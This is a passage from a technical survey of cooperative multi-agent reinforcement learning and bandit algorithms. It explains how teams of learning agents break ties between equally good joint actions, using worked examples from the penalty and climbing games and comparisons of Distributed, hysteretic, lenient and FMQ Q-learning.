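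After the opening sweep, each agent has one sample of each joint action. Suppose agent 1's sample of (2,1) is higher than its sample of (1,2), and agent 2's samples are the other way around. Agent 1 plays 2 as its part of (2,1), agent 2 plays 2 as its part of (1,2), and the team gets (2,2). Both agents record this correctly, but it changes only their estimates of (2,2), where each agent's part is also 2. The exploration bonus doesn't change their choices, because the other three joint actions have one sample each, so their bonuses are equal and their ranking stays the same. The agents play (2,2) forever. In this example, they disagree after the sweep in half of all runs, and then lose 0.6 in every later round.

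The fix is to stop each agent from acting on its own ranking. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (Chang and Lu, 2023) does this with an algorithm called mUCB-Intervals. The agents share a list of candidate joint actions and play them in rotation. Each agent keeps a confidence interval around its average reward for every candidate. If its interval for the next candidate lies entirely below its interval for another, the agent deliberately plays a different action from the one the candidate assigns it. All the agents see that the team did not play the candidate and remove it from the list.

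For example, the list might be (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), and agent 1's data might show that (1,1) is clearly worse than (2,1). When (1,1) comes up, agent 1 plays 2 instead of 1. Agent 2 has not ruled out (1,1), so it plays 1, and the team plays (2,1). Agent 2 removes (1,1) in response, even if its own intervals still overlap, and the rotation moves on to (1,2).

The agents' lists become equal here, although their averages never do. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (Feng, Parada and colleagues, 2026) proves this by an induction like the one for mQ-learning. The next candidate depends only on the list and the position in it, and removals depend only on actions that everyone sees. In the paper's version, the agents discard the reward from a signalling round, so the counts stay equal too. Each removal takes one round, however many agents object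 at once, so with nine joint actions the team uses at most eight rounds for signalling in total.

With this procedure, the agents don't have to break exact ties. The intervals of two equally good joint actions keep overlapping, so with high probability both stay on the list, and two robots at the obstacle would alternate between "both left" and "both right". They lose no reward by alternating, because they always pick the same joint action at the same time.

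Removals are permanent, so one agent that gets a series of unlucky rewards can remove the best joint action for the whole team. A robot that skids by accident can do the same, because the other agents can't tell the skid from an objection. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set the width of the intervals by the length of the whole run, which the agents must know in advance. If the width depended only on the rounds played so far, the chance of a wrong removal would not shrink as the run got longer, and a single wrong removal lowers the team's expected reward in every later round.

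Xu and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several states by keeping a list for each state. Every agent computes an upper and a lower estimate of each joint Q-value, and objects when the upper estimate of the proposed joint action is below the lower estimate of another. They give the same regret bound as for common rewards, but the proof appears to have a gap. Both estimates use the same optimistic value for the next state, so the lower estimate can exceed the true value while the next state is still poorly explored. An agent could then mistakenly object to the best joint action. The original method does not have this problem because bandit problems have no next state.

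Agents with continuous actions can communicate more than an objection. In *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, Parada, Zhao and Chang (2026) let agents encode an average reward in the exact position of an action. The others decode it, and every agent takes the mean of all the averages. The agents' estimates are then identical again, and better because they use every agent's samples. The paper's simulations assume perfect pooling and leave out the encoding step.

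### Case C: separate rewards, unseen actions

Agents that have separate rewards and cannot see one another act would not notice an objection, so they must rely on a schedule fixed in advance. They first explore by playing every joint action in an agreed order, so that each knows which joint action produced each reward. Each then commits to the joint action that looks best in its own data.

Xu and colleagues' version, mEXC, explores for $(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ of the $K$ episodes, which is about 45,000 out of a million with ten states and nine joint actions. During exploration, the agents play the joint action they have tried least in the current state and break ties lexicographically. This requires only visit counts, which are the same for every agent. Afterwards, each agent plays its part of the joint action with the highest value in its own table, again breaking ties lexicographically. The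 stated regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, which is worse than the $\sqrt T$ of the other two cases.

Contrary to the proof sketch, agents whose tables are all close to the true values can still disagree on the greedy joint action when two joint actions tie. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both optimal. An agent prefers $x$ if its signed error on $x$ is larger than its signed error on $y$. If the noise is symmetric and independent across agents, each agent prefers $x$ with probability ½, so two agents disagree half the time.

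More exploration makes the errors smaller but does not change which of them is larger. The lexicographic order doesn't help either, because two noisy averages are almost never exactly equal.

With a gap $g$ between the two true values, normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ samples of each, an agent prefers the better one with probability $q=\Phi\!\left(g\sqrt n/(\sigma\sqrt2)\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Two agents then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. For $\sigma=1$:

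| Gap | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 36% | 2.5% | almost 0 |
| **0.01** | 49.8% | 48% | 36% |
| **0** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At the obstacle, the robots average 2.5, the same as if each had tossed its own coin and never explored. Each pair has stopped learning, so it gets the same result every time it meets the obstacle.

In a task with states, the agents are somewhat less likely to disagree. They all see the same transitions, so their tables share part of their error. If the errors are normal and half their variance is shared, the chance of disagreement is one in three, and more exploration still does not reduce it.

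According to Chang and Lu's 2023 paper, explore-then-commit needs a unique optimum, because otherwise agents commit to different optima with constant probability. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that regret is then linear. mEXC's bound, as stated, therefore cannot hold for every problem. The guarantee by Feng and colleagues does assume a positive gap between the best joint action and the next, and under their standard schedule the time before the guarantee takes effect grows exponentially as the gap shrinks. Their simulation does not test this growth, since it used a single gap of 0.34. Over a million rounds with two agents, total regret was 214 with common rewards, 4,115 with visible actions and 292 with neither.

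### Treating close values as tied

One remedy is for each agent to treat as tied all joint actions whose estimates are within a tolerance $\tau$ of its highest estimate, then take the first of them in the lexicographic order. The agents' value tables can then differ, as long as they produce the same set of tied actions.

To see when this works, suppose every agent's estimates are all within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, and let a joint action fall short of the optimum by $g$. An agent's highest estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and its estimate of this joint action is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, so the shortfall that the agent measures lies between $g-2\varepsilon$ and $g+2\varepsilon$. Every agent includes all the optimal joint actions if $2\varepsilon\le\tau$. Every agent leaves out all the others if $\tau<\Delta-2\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest shortfall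 of any joint action that is not optimal. Together,

$$2\varepsilon\le\tau<\Delta-2\varepsilon.$$

The best choice is $\tau=\Delta/2$, and then it is enough for the estimates to be within $\Delta/4$ of the truth.

At the obstacle, the optimum is 10 and the next best value is 0, so $\Delta=10$ and the tolerance should be 5. If the rewards have normal noise with a standard deviation of 5, a standard bound on the error of an average shows that 66 samples of each joint action are enough for both robots to identify the right set of optimal joint actions with 99% probability. They then follow the convention and go left together. Without the tolerance, they would disagree half the time no matter how many samples they took.

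The designer has to know roughly how large $\Delta$ is. If the tolerance is too small, the noise splits the tie again. If it is too large, all the agents may choose the same inferior joint action. If that loses up to $\eta$ in each state, the loss over a whole task with discount factor $\gamma$ can reach $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\eta$ when $\gamma=0.9$.

A designer who doesn't know $\Delta$ can let the tolerance shrink as the data accumulate, but more slowly than the errors do. The errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so a tolerance proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ will eventually satisfy both conditions for any fixed $\Delta$. Optimal Adaptive Learning, an algorithm for learning a convention through repeated play, uses this kind of shrinking tolerance. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that commit only once, as in mEXC, because they may commit before the tolerance satisfies both conditions.

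For any tolerance in use at a given moment, there may also be a joint action whose shortfall is almost exactly $\tau$. Say "both right" is worth 10, "both left" is worth 9, and the tolerance is 1. Robot 1 measures a shortfall of 0.98, counts the two as tied and goes left, since left comes first in the order. Robot 2 measures 1.03, sees no tie and goes right. They disagree about half the time, and more data will not help. The tolerance has cured the exact tie by moving the trouble to a gap of 1. (Had "both right" come first in the order, both robots would have gone right whatever they measured, so a joint action at the edge does harm only when it comes before the optimal ones.)

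No fixed rule can avoid this problem. If the value of "both left" rises smoothly from far below that of "both right" to far above it, an agent following any sensible rule goes from almost always choosing right to almost always choosing left. The probability of choosing left changes smoothly, so at some point it is ½, and two agents with independent data then disagree half the time. Parada and colleagues find the same problem when agents must round a noisy estimate to the same number. If the true value lies near a rounding boundary, the chance of disagreement approaches ½ however many samples the agents take.

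One way to make the agents' rounded estimates agree is to randomise the rounding boundary. Before learning starts, the agents draw one random offset between 0 and 1 that they all know, and each adds it to its estimate before rounding down. The true value may still be near a boundary if the offset is unlucky, but the bound on the chance of disagreement shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ wherever the true value lies.

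The same trick works for the tolerance. Suppose the robots draw a common $\tau$ uniformly between 0.5 and 2.5, and their estimates are within 0.05 of the truth. "Both left" has a shortfall of 1, so they can disagree about it only if $\tau$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. They therefore disagree at most 10% of the time, compared with 50% when $\tau=1$. Four times as much data would halve that limit. If many joint actions have shortfalls near the tolerance, the risks add up and the team needs more data.

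The same device appears in research on reproducible experiments. In *Replicable Bandits*, Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues (2022) look for algorithms that choose the same sequence of actions in two runs with independent rewards. Two such runs are in the same position as two agents in Case C, so a replicable algorithm applied to joint actions would also coordinate a team. In *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits*, Komiyama, Ito and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm that explores in phases and commits only when the best average leads the second best by $2+U$ times a confidence width, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that both runs share. It assumes that no two actions are equally good. At an exact tie, the lead would stay near zero and the agents would keep exploring, including bad joint actions. Komiyama and colleagues' elimination version should suit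 a team better, since it can drop the bad actions and keep using the tied ones. The extra regret is proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the permitted chance of disagreement, so cutting that chance from 10% to 1% makes the extra regret about a hundred times larger.

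## What cooperative Q-learning algorithms do at a tie

Agents with identical value tables and a shared ordering of joint actions never miscoordinate at a tie. Most cooperative versions of Q-learning require less than this, and several have no rule for ties. Buşoniu and colleagues sort them into three groups. In coordination-free methods, such as Team Q-learning and Distributed Q-learning, each agent learns and acts without a separate step for reaching agreement. In coordination-based methods, the agents choose a joint action together, for instance using a coordination graph. Indirect methods bias each agent toward actions that are likely to bring good rewards, which tends to steer the team toward a common choice. They include joint-action learners, the Frequency Maximum Q-value heuristic and Optimal Adaptive Learning.

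A designer can add conventions, roles or communication to methods from any group, but not every combination works. An agent that stores values only for its own actions cannot use the lexicographic convention, because it has no joint actions to put in order.

### Two different failures

Agents that store only their own values and ignore their teammates are independent learners. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives five reasons why a team of them may fail. Several joint actions may be equally good, and the agents may not settle on the same one. Teammates change their policies as they learn, so the value of an agent's action keeps shifting. Rewards may be random, and an agent cannot tell bad luck from a teammate's mistake. Teammates also explore. If each of ten agents explores 10% of the time, at least one of them explores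 on about 65% of plays. Finally, penalties for miscoordination can make an optimal action look worse than a safe one.

The penalties lead to a failure that has nothing to do with ties. Claus and Boutilier introduced a game that can produce both kinds. In their penalty game, two agents each choose a, b or c, and $k$ is zero or negative:

| | a₂ | b₂ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 10 | 0 | k |
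| **b₁** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c₁** | k | 0 | 10 |

"Both a" and "both c" are optimal. If one agent plays a and the other plays c, they fail to coordinate and receive $k$. "Both b" is worth only 2, but it is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches actions while the other keeps playing b gets 0. A Nash equilibrium worth less than the optimum, like this one, is called an inferior equilibrium.

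Suppose $k=-100$ and the partner is still exploring and plays each action a third of the time. An independent learner then finds that a and c are each worth $(10+0-100)/3=-30$ on average, while b is worth 0.67. Both agents drift toward b and so coordinate on the wrong joint action. If the partner chooses evenly, b looks best whenever $k$ is below −8.

The same failure can occur where there is no tie. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has a single optimum, "both a":

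| | a₂ | b₂ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b₁** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c₁** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 chooses evenly among its actions, agent 1's actions a, b and c are worth −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so agent 1 starts with c. Agent 2 starts with c for the same reason, and they earn 5. Agent 1 then learns that b earns 6 against c, agent 2 switches to b, and they earn 7. They keep playing b because either agent would get −30 by trying a alone.

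A convention would not help these agents, because each has learned that its part of the optimum is bad.

### Agents that learn joint values

In Team Q-learning, each agent sees everyone's actions and stores a value for every joint action in every state. It then plays its own part of the joint action with the highest value. If every state has exactly one optimal joint action, all the agents find it and the team plays optimally. Buşoniu and colleagues note that this is rarely the case, and the algorithm has no rule for ties. In the penalty game with $k=-100$, two agents with perfect tables that each choose at random between a and c average

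$$\tfrac14(10+10-100-100)=-45,$$

which is much worse than the 2 they would get from the inferior equilibrium.

Noise in the rewards can hide this flaw. If all the agents receive the same random rewards, their tables stay identical and two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so every agent has the same slight preference and the team coordinates by accident. The flaw is more likely to show up when rewards are deterministic and estimates can tie exactly. Adding the lexicographic convention fixes it, as in mQ-learning.

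Seven agents with six actions each need 279,936 joint values per state, whereas seven independent learners need 42 values between them.

Joint-action learners, which Claus and Boutilier study, also store joint values, but each agent counts how often its teammates have chosen each action. It treats these frequencies as their strategies and values its own action accordingly:

$$EV(a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}Q(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}f_j(a_j),$$

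where $f_j(a_j)$ is the share of past plays in which agent $j$ chose $a_j$. The counts can break a tie. If robot 2 has gone left at the obstacle in six of ten encounters, going left is worth 6 to robot 1 and going right is worth −2, so robot 1 goes left.

They can also lead to the inferior equilibrium. In the penalty game with $k=-100$, suppose agent 2 has played a six times and c four times. Agent 1 then values a at −34, c at −56 and b at 0. It plays b, even though it has learned that the joint action (a, a) is worth 10. Action a is the best choice only if agent 2 has played it more than 91% of the time.

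Claus and Boutilier compared joint-action learners with independent learners in the game that pays 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Both kinds used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$ and lowers the temperature $\tau$ over time, so agents increasingly choose the actions with the highest Q-values. Over 100 trials, the independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two optima about half the time. The joint-action learners did only slightly better. Their belief-weighted values are close to the averages that independent learners store, so the extra information barely affects their choices.

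Claus and Boutilier also prove that both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium in a repeated game with a common reward, provided that the learning rate falls suitably, the agents keep trying every action, and exploration fades. Two agents therefore cannot keep failing at a tie forever. If they play parts of two different optimal joint actions and the result is not optimal, either agent could gain by switching to the other's plan, so they are not at an equilibrium. They can still converge to "both b". At $k=-100$, Claus and Boutilier consider that outcome virtually certain, and in their simulations the chance of reaching an optimum rose as the penalty moved toward zero.

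They tried three ways to make joint-action learners more ambitious, using $k=-10$:

- The optimistic rule values each action by the best joint value it could lead to, which is 10 for a, 2 for b and 10 for c. It did poorly because it does not coordinate the choice between a and c. Agents that split evenly between the two average 0.
- The weighted rule multiplies the best joint value by the estimated probability that the partner will play the matching part. It reached an optimum every time.
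- The combined rule mixes the optimistic value with the ordinary expected value. It also reached an optimum every time and earned more along the way.

These were preliminary experiments, but they show that optimism gets agents away from the inferior equilibrium and leaves them with the tie.

### Distributed Q-learning keeps the first optimum it finds

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a method that handles both problems in deterministic tasks without letting agents see one another's actions. Each agent stores values for its own actions and never lowers them:

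$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow\max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\right\}.$$

An agent ignores penalties, assuming they came from a teammate's mistake or exploration. It also stores its policy separately from its values. It changes the policy in a state only if its highest value there has strictly increased, and then it adopts the action it just played.

In the following example from the penalty game with $k=-100$, all values start at −100, the lowest reward. Agent 1's initial policy is b and agent 2's is a.

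| Play | Joint action | Reward | Agent 1's values for a, b, c | Agent 2's values for a, b, c | Policies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a | 0 | −100, 0, −100 | 0, −100, −100 | b, a |
| 2 | b, b | 2 | −100, 2, −100 | 0, 2, −100 | b, b |
| 3 | c, c | 10 | −100, 2, 10 | 0, 2, 10 | c, c |
| 4 | a, c | −100 | −100, 2, 10 | 0, 2, 10 | c, c |
| 5 | a, a | 10 | 10, 2, 10 | 10, 2, 10 | c, c |

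After play 5, both agents rate a and c equally. Choosing between them at random would again average −45. Instead, both keep c, because "both a" equalled but did not exceed the best value they already had.

The agents switch together because each agent's highest value is the highest reward the team has received so far. Every agent receives the same reward, so this value is the same for all of them and rises on the same play. Each agent then adopts its part of the joint action that raised it. The same holds in tasks with several states. If the agents' highest values agree in every state, they all compute the same update target, so their highest values still agree after the update.

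This also works when the agents must do different things. At the crossroads, the first time one car crosses while the other stops, each car keeps the action it took. The cars need no ranking or labels, because their random exploration has already made them behave differently.

Buşoniu and colleagues call the method coordination-free, whereas Matignon and colleagues describe its policy rule as a social convention. The convention is unusual because nobody can know in advance which optimum the team will adopt, as that depends on the order in which the agents explore.

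The method provably finds an optimal joint policy in deterministic tasks if rewards are positive and all values start at zero, but it can fail when rewards are random. Matignon and colleagues tested it on a version of the climbing game in which "both b" gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward is 7, but after one lucky play the agents store 14, which is more than the 11 they could get from "both a". The agents found the optimum in 7% of trials. They still coordinate in such cases because they all saw the same lucky reward, but they choose the wrong joint action.

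A slip can do worse damage by locking the team into a penalty. Suppose agent 1 intends to play c but accidentally plays a, agent 2 plays a, and the team receives 10 for the first time. Agent 1 attributes the reward to c and agent 2 attributes it to a, so from then on they play c and a and receive −100. Neither ever changes its policy, because both ignore the penalty and no later reward can exceed 10.

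Programmers should also check the condition for changing the policy. The short pseudocode in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2008) changes the policy whenever the value of the action just played rises, even if another action is still better. Agents following it literally could find "both a", later try "both b" for the first time, and switch to b because its value had risen from 0 to 2.

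Lauer and Riedmiller later proposed a version for random rewards, in which each agent keeps a numbered list of values for each action. If all the agents choose the same number, that number stands for one joint action, and they can average its rewards without seeing each other's actions. Matignon and colleagues point out that the lists grow with the number of joint actions, which makes the method impractical for tasks with many states.

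### Partial optimism

Other independent learners pay some attention to low rewards, so that they can cope with randomness. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a larger learning rate when an estimate should rise than when it should fall. With $\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a_i)$,

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta&\text{if }\delta\ge0\\ \beta\,\delta&\text{if }\delta<0\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\beta<\alpha.$$

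In the penalty game with $k=-10$ and a partner that chooses each action equally often, an ordinary independent learner values a and c at 0 and b at 0.67. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the estimates settle around 7.5 for a and c and 1.67 for b, so the agent prefers a and c, its parts of the optimal joint actions. The estimates for a and c exceed the estimate for b if $\beta/\alpha<8/|k|$. For $k=-100$, $\beta$ must be less than 8% of $\alpha$. A designer who doesn't know the size of the penalties can therefore easily choose too large a $\beta$. Too small a $\beta$ makes the agents overrate lucky rewards.

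Hysteretic learning has no rule for ties, and in this example a and c have equal values. The agents settle on one of them only because chance makes it look slightly better, each agent adapts to the other, and exploration fades.

Lenient learners start out optimistic and become more critical with experience. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, give each action a temperature $T$, which falls every time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its estimate. With their settings, it learns from a lower reward with probability

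$$0.01+2.5^{-2T}.$$

An action's temperature starts at 500 and drops by 0.5% each time the agent chooses it. The agent must choose an action about 1,240 times before it learns from even 17% of that action's low rewards.

In ten batches of 1,000 runs of the penalty game with $k=-10$, an average of 494.6 runs per batch ended with both agents playing a and 505.4 with both playing c. This is about the split one would expect from tossing a fair coin once per run for the whole team. The agents broke the tie in every run, although the algorithm has no rule for doing so.

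The Frequency Maximum Q-value heuristic, or FMQ, looks at how often an action has produced its best reward. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, report that agents using it almost always reach the optimal joint action, even when miscoordination is costly. Each agent stores the average reward $Q(a)$ of each of its actions, the highest reward $R_{\max}(a)$ and the share $F(a)$ of plays that earned it. It then chooses by Boltzmann exploration using

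$$E(a)=Q(a)+c\,F(a)\,R_{\max}(a),$$

where $c$ is a weight that the designer sets. In the climbing game, with an evenly choosing partner and $c=10$, agent 1 scores a at 30.3, b at 17.7 and c at 18.3. The bonus has moved the optimal action from last place to first. In the penalty game with $k=-100$, the same weight would leave b in front, and $c$ would have to exceed 11.5. The bonus is also the same for both tied actions, so it takes chance and fading exploration to separate them.

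FMQ depends heavily on how exploration fades. The 2008 study by Matignon and colleagues found that it solved the climbing game in only 23% of trials when agents explored at a constant rate of 10%. If an agent has chosen an action 50 times before it first earns the top reward, $F$ drops to 1/50 and the agent may abandon the action. Their modified version resets $F$ to 1 when a new best reward arrives, and replaces the bonus with

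$$E(a)=(1-F(a))\,Q(a)+F(a)\,R_{\max}(a),$$

which does away with the weight $c$. It also borrows the policy rule from Distributed Q-learning: an agent keeps its current action as long as no other has a higher score. This version, recursive FMQ, therefore has an explicit way to break ties, though only in games with a single state.

### Later results on the penalty game

In 2012, Matignon and colleagues tested these methods over 500 trials per setting. For larger teams, they used an extended game that pays 10 if at least half the agents play a and the rest play c. With five agents, 16 joint actions are optimal. The random version also has a mediocre outcome that sometimes pays 12. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended at an optimal joint action.

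| | Two agents, k = 0 | Two agents, k = −100 | Five agents, fixed rewards | Five agents, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent Q-learning** | 100 | 97 | 100 | 10 |
| **Distributed Q-learning** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Hysteretic Q-learning** | 100 | 100 | 91 | 56 |
| **Recursive FMQ** | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

With $k=0$, the tie is the agents' main difficulty, and every method solved it, including ordinary independent learners. Matignon and colleagues suggest that reducing exploration over time acts as a tie-breaking rule. In the larger games, they report that teams that missed the optimum always ended up at an inferior equilibrium, so those trials did not fail because of a tie.

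The independent learners' 97% success rate depended on careful tuning. They used Boltzmann exploration and multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor after each play. They succeeded in 96.6% of trials with a factor of 0.997, in 73% with 0.998 and in none with 0.9. The 2008 study reported 64% for the same game.

Tasks with several states are harder. In one that Matignon and colleagues took from Boutilier, agent 1 first chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a state where the two agents must match their actions to get a higher reward. With a penalty of −100 for a mismatch, independent learners found the better route in 6% of trials, while Distributed Q-learning and hysteretic learners always found it. When the safe route's reward was randomly 14 or 0, hysteretic learners found the better route most often, in 39% of trials. Distributed Q-learning never found it because its agents valued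 the safe route at 14.

The methods also perform differently in the climbing game when rewards are random. When every joint action gave one of two rewards at random, Matignon and colleagues' recursive FMQ found the optimum in 58% of trials. In a very similar game, Panait and colleagues' lenient learners found it in 93.5% of runs, and the original FMQ in about 40%. Buşoniu and colleagues restrict FMQ to deterministic tasks, which is slightly too strict, because FMQ found the optimum in every trial of the 2008 study when only "both b" had a random reward.

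### Conditions for optimal play

Three conditions are together enough to guarantee that a cooperative team of Q-learners plays optimally, as Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, proved in 2007:

1. Each agent has learned a best response to what the others do.
2. No agent prefers an action that belongs to no optimal joint action. (They call the opposite case maximal action shadowing.)
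3. There is only one optimal joint action.

By the first two conditions, each agent's action belongs to at least one optimal joint action. The agents agree on which joint actions are optimal, and there is only one, so their actions together form that joint action.

The algorithms differ in how they handle these conditions. Team Q-learning meets the second condition by storing joint values and assumes the third holds. Distributed Q-learning meets the second through optimistic updates and uses its policy rule where the third fails. Hysteretic learning addresses only the second. Fulda and Ventura prefer to satisfy the conditions by changing the algorithm rather than the task, because changing the task restricts where the agents can be used.

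Their third condition is stricter than necessary because it also rules out harmless ties. If $k$ were 10 in the penalty game, for example, the agents could mix a and c freely, but the condition would still fail.

Fulda and Ventura used the conditions to design an algorithm called Incremental Policy Learning. Each agent learns the values of joint actions and keeps a probability for each of its own actions. Whenever a reward at least equals the highest value in its table, the agent raises the probability of the action it just played from $p$ to $p+\alpha(1-p)$ and lowers the others in proportion. Suppose two robots at the obstacle start at 50% left and 50% right, with $\alpha=0.2$. After they first succeed by both going left, each goes left 60% of the time. The chance of "both left" is now 36%, against 16% for "both right", so the next time they succeed, they will probably both have gone left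 again.

In tests on games with five actions per agent and five equally good optima, the agents always settled on an optimum when they learned the values first. When they learned values and probabilities together, they sometimes committed before the values were accurate, and a smaller $\alpha$ gave better results.

### What a newer review adds

Recent work has moved away from the three groups in the 2008 survey. Garrido-Merchán's 2026 monograph sorts problems by type of game and covers which learning methods are sound for each type and what they converge to. It also pairs policies that use shared randomness with the game-theoretic concept of correlated equilibrium. The coin that both robots can see at the obstacle is an example, since neither robot gains by ignoring it.

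Garrido-Merchán also warns that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the safer choice when agents are unsure of one another, rather than the one with the highest reward. This warning does not apply to two agents with two actions each and a common reward. Leaving either equilibrium leads to the same two mismatched outcomes, so each agent loses more by leaving the better equilibrium, which is therefore also the risk-dominant one. With three actions each, as in the climbing and penalty games, a team can settle on a joint action with a lower reward than the best one.

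In the table below, every agent sees the state, its own action and its reward. The guarantees for independent and joint-action learners cover repeated games with one state.

| Algorithm | What each agent stores | Sees teammates' actions? | What happens at a tie | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team Q-learning** | joint values | yes | each agent chooses at random | optimal if every state has one optimum |
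| **Joint-action learners** | joint values, counts of teammates' actions | yes | past choices tip the balance | an equilibrium, possibly inferior |
| **Incremental Policy Learning** | joint values, action probabilities | yes | successes make the same choice more likely | optimal in deterministic games if the values converge first |
| **Independent Q-learning** | own values | no | chance and fading exploration decide | an equilibrium, possibly inferior |
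| **Distributed Q-learning** | own values, current policy | no | agents keep the first optimum they find | optimal in deterministic tasks |
| **Hysteretic Q-learning** | own values | no | chance and fading exploration decide | none |
| **Lenient learning** | own values, a temperature per action | no | chance and fading exploration decide | none |
| **FMQ** | average and best rewards, counts | no | chance and fading exploration decide | none |
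| **Recursive FMQ** | average and best rewards, frequencies, current policy | no | agents keep their current action | none; single-state games only |

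## Learning a convention through repeated play

Sometimes nobody can give the agents a shared order for breaking ties. The robots may come from different makers, or the designer may not know which teammates a robot will meet. If the agents face the same tie many times, they can settle on a convention by adjusting their choices based on what happened before, but the team loses reward whenever they fail to coordinate in the meantime.

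### Choosing at random until the team agrees

In the simplest rule, each agent picks at random among its potentially individually optimal actions until the team succeeds, then keeps playing its action from that round. The agents only need to recognise success, either from the reward or from seeing one another's actions.

When $m$ joint actions are tied and each agent's action is different in each of them, $n$ agents that choose independently and uniformly at random all pick the same joint action with probability $m^{1-n}$. They therefore need $m^{n-1}$ attempts on average to agree. With two tied joint actions, two agents need two attempts on average, and ten agents need 512.

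The rule also works if the agents don't know which joint actions are optimal. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2003) proposes a version for repeated games in which the agents play at random for a fixed number of rounds. Each then returns to the action it played when the team first received its highest reward. These actions fit together because the agents played them in the same round. Two agents with $k$ actions each find a given optimal joint action within $k^3$ rounds with probability close to $1-e^{-k}$. With three actions each, they find it within 27 rounds about 96% of the time. At the obstacle, where two of the nine joint actions are optimal, they find at least one of the two 99.9% of the time. Like Distributed Q-learning, the rule can fail when rewards are random, because a bad joint action may yield the highest reward by chance.

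Delay has a price too. Suppose two robots must carry a crate through either of two doors. They earn 10 once they pick the same door, and if they pick different doors they try again on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value $V$ of the task satisfies

$$V=0.5\cdot10+0.5\cdot0.9\,V,$$

so $V\approx9.1$ instead of 10. For ten robots, each tossing its own coin, the value is only 0.19. If two robots lose 10 every time they pick different doors, the equation becomes

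$$V=0.5\cdot10+0.5\,(-10+0.9\,V),$$

and $V=0$. On average, the penalties cancel out the whole reward.

The result is quite different if the robots carry a new crate every round and can keep using the door they agreed on. A team that has agreed earns 10 per round, for a discounted total of $10/(1-0.9)=100$. A team that still has to agree, and loses 10 for every miss, has an expected total of 81.8. The penalties are the same as before, but agreeing now brings a reward in every later round.

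### Planning with the state of the agreement

A planner therefore needs to know whether the team has already agreed on a joint action. Boutilier's 1999 paper adds this information to the state. It extends value iteration, which starts from a table of provisional values and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The extended table has one entry for each pair of world state and coordination mechanism state. When agents choose at random until they agree, the mechanism has two states, agreed and not agreed.

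Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the argument with a repeated game. Agent 1 chooses between a safe route worth 6 and a state in which the two agents receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they do not. The game then starts again.

An agent that treats every visit as a fresh pair of coin tosses values the matching state at 0 and always takes the safe route. An agent that assumes perfect coordination values it at 10 and always enters. Let $V_1$ be the value of the game to a team that has agreed and $V_0$ its value to one that has not, and let $\gamma$ discount one whole round. Then

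$$V_1=\max\{6,\,10\}+\gamma V_1,$$
$$V_0=\max\left\{6+\gamma V_0,\ \tfrac12(10+\gamma V_1)+\tfrac12(-10+\gamma V_0)\right\}.$$

If value iteration starts from zeros, its first pass gives the values with one round left, its second pass the values with two rounds left, and so on. With $\gamma=0.9$:

| Rounds left | Agreed | Not agreed, safe route now | Not agreed, enter now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
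| **2** | 19.0 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| **3** | 27.1 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| **4** | 34.4 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| **5** | 41.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |

A team that has not agreed on a convention should take the safe route if it has four or fewer rounds left, and enter if it has five or more. If the game never ends, entering is worth 81.8 and always taking the safe route is worth 60. Entering is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.75.

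Boutilier's paper also illustrates the benefits of generalising a mechanism. For example, robots that have settled on left at one obstacle might start with left at the next. A drawback of the method is that it needs a larger table, because a mechanism that relies on the agents' past choices can be in many states and the planner needs a value for each.

### Predicting the others from their past choices

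Agents can also break ties using their teammates' past actions. In fictitious play, each agent predicts its teammates' actions from how often they have chosen each one, then plays a best response, meaning an action with the highest expected reward given those frequencies. Joint-action learners predict their teammates the same way, but here the agents already know the rewards and only need to settle the tie.

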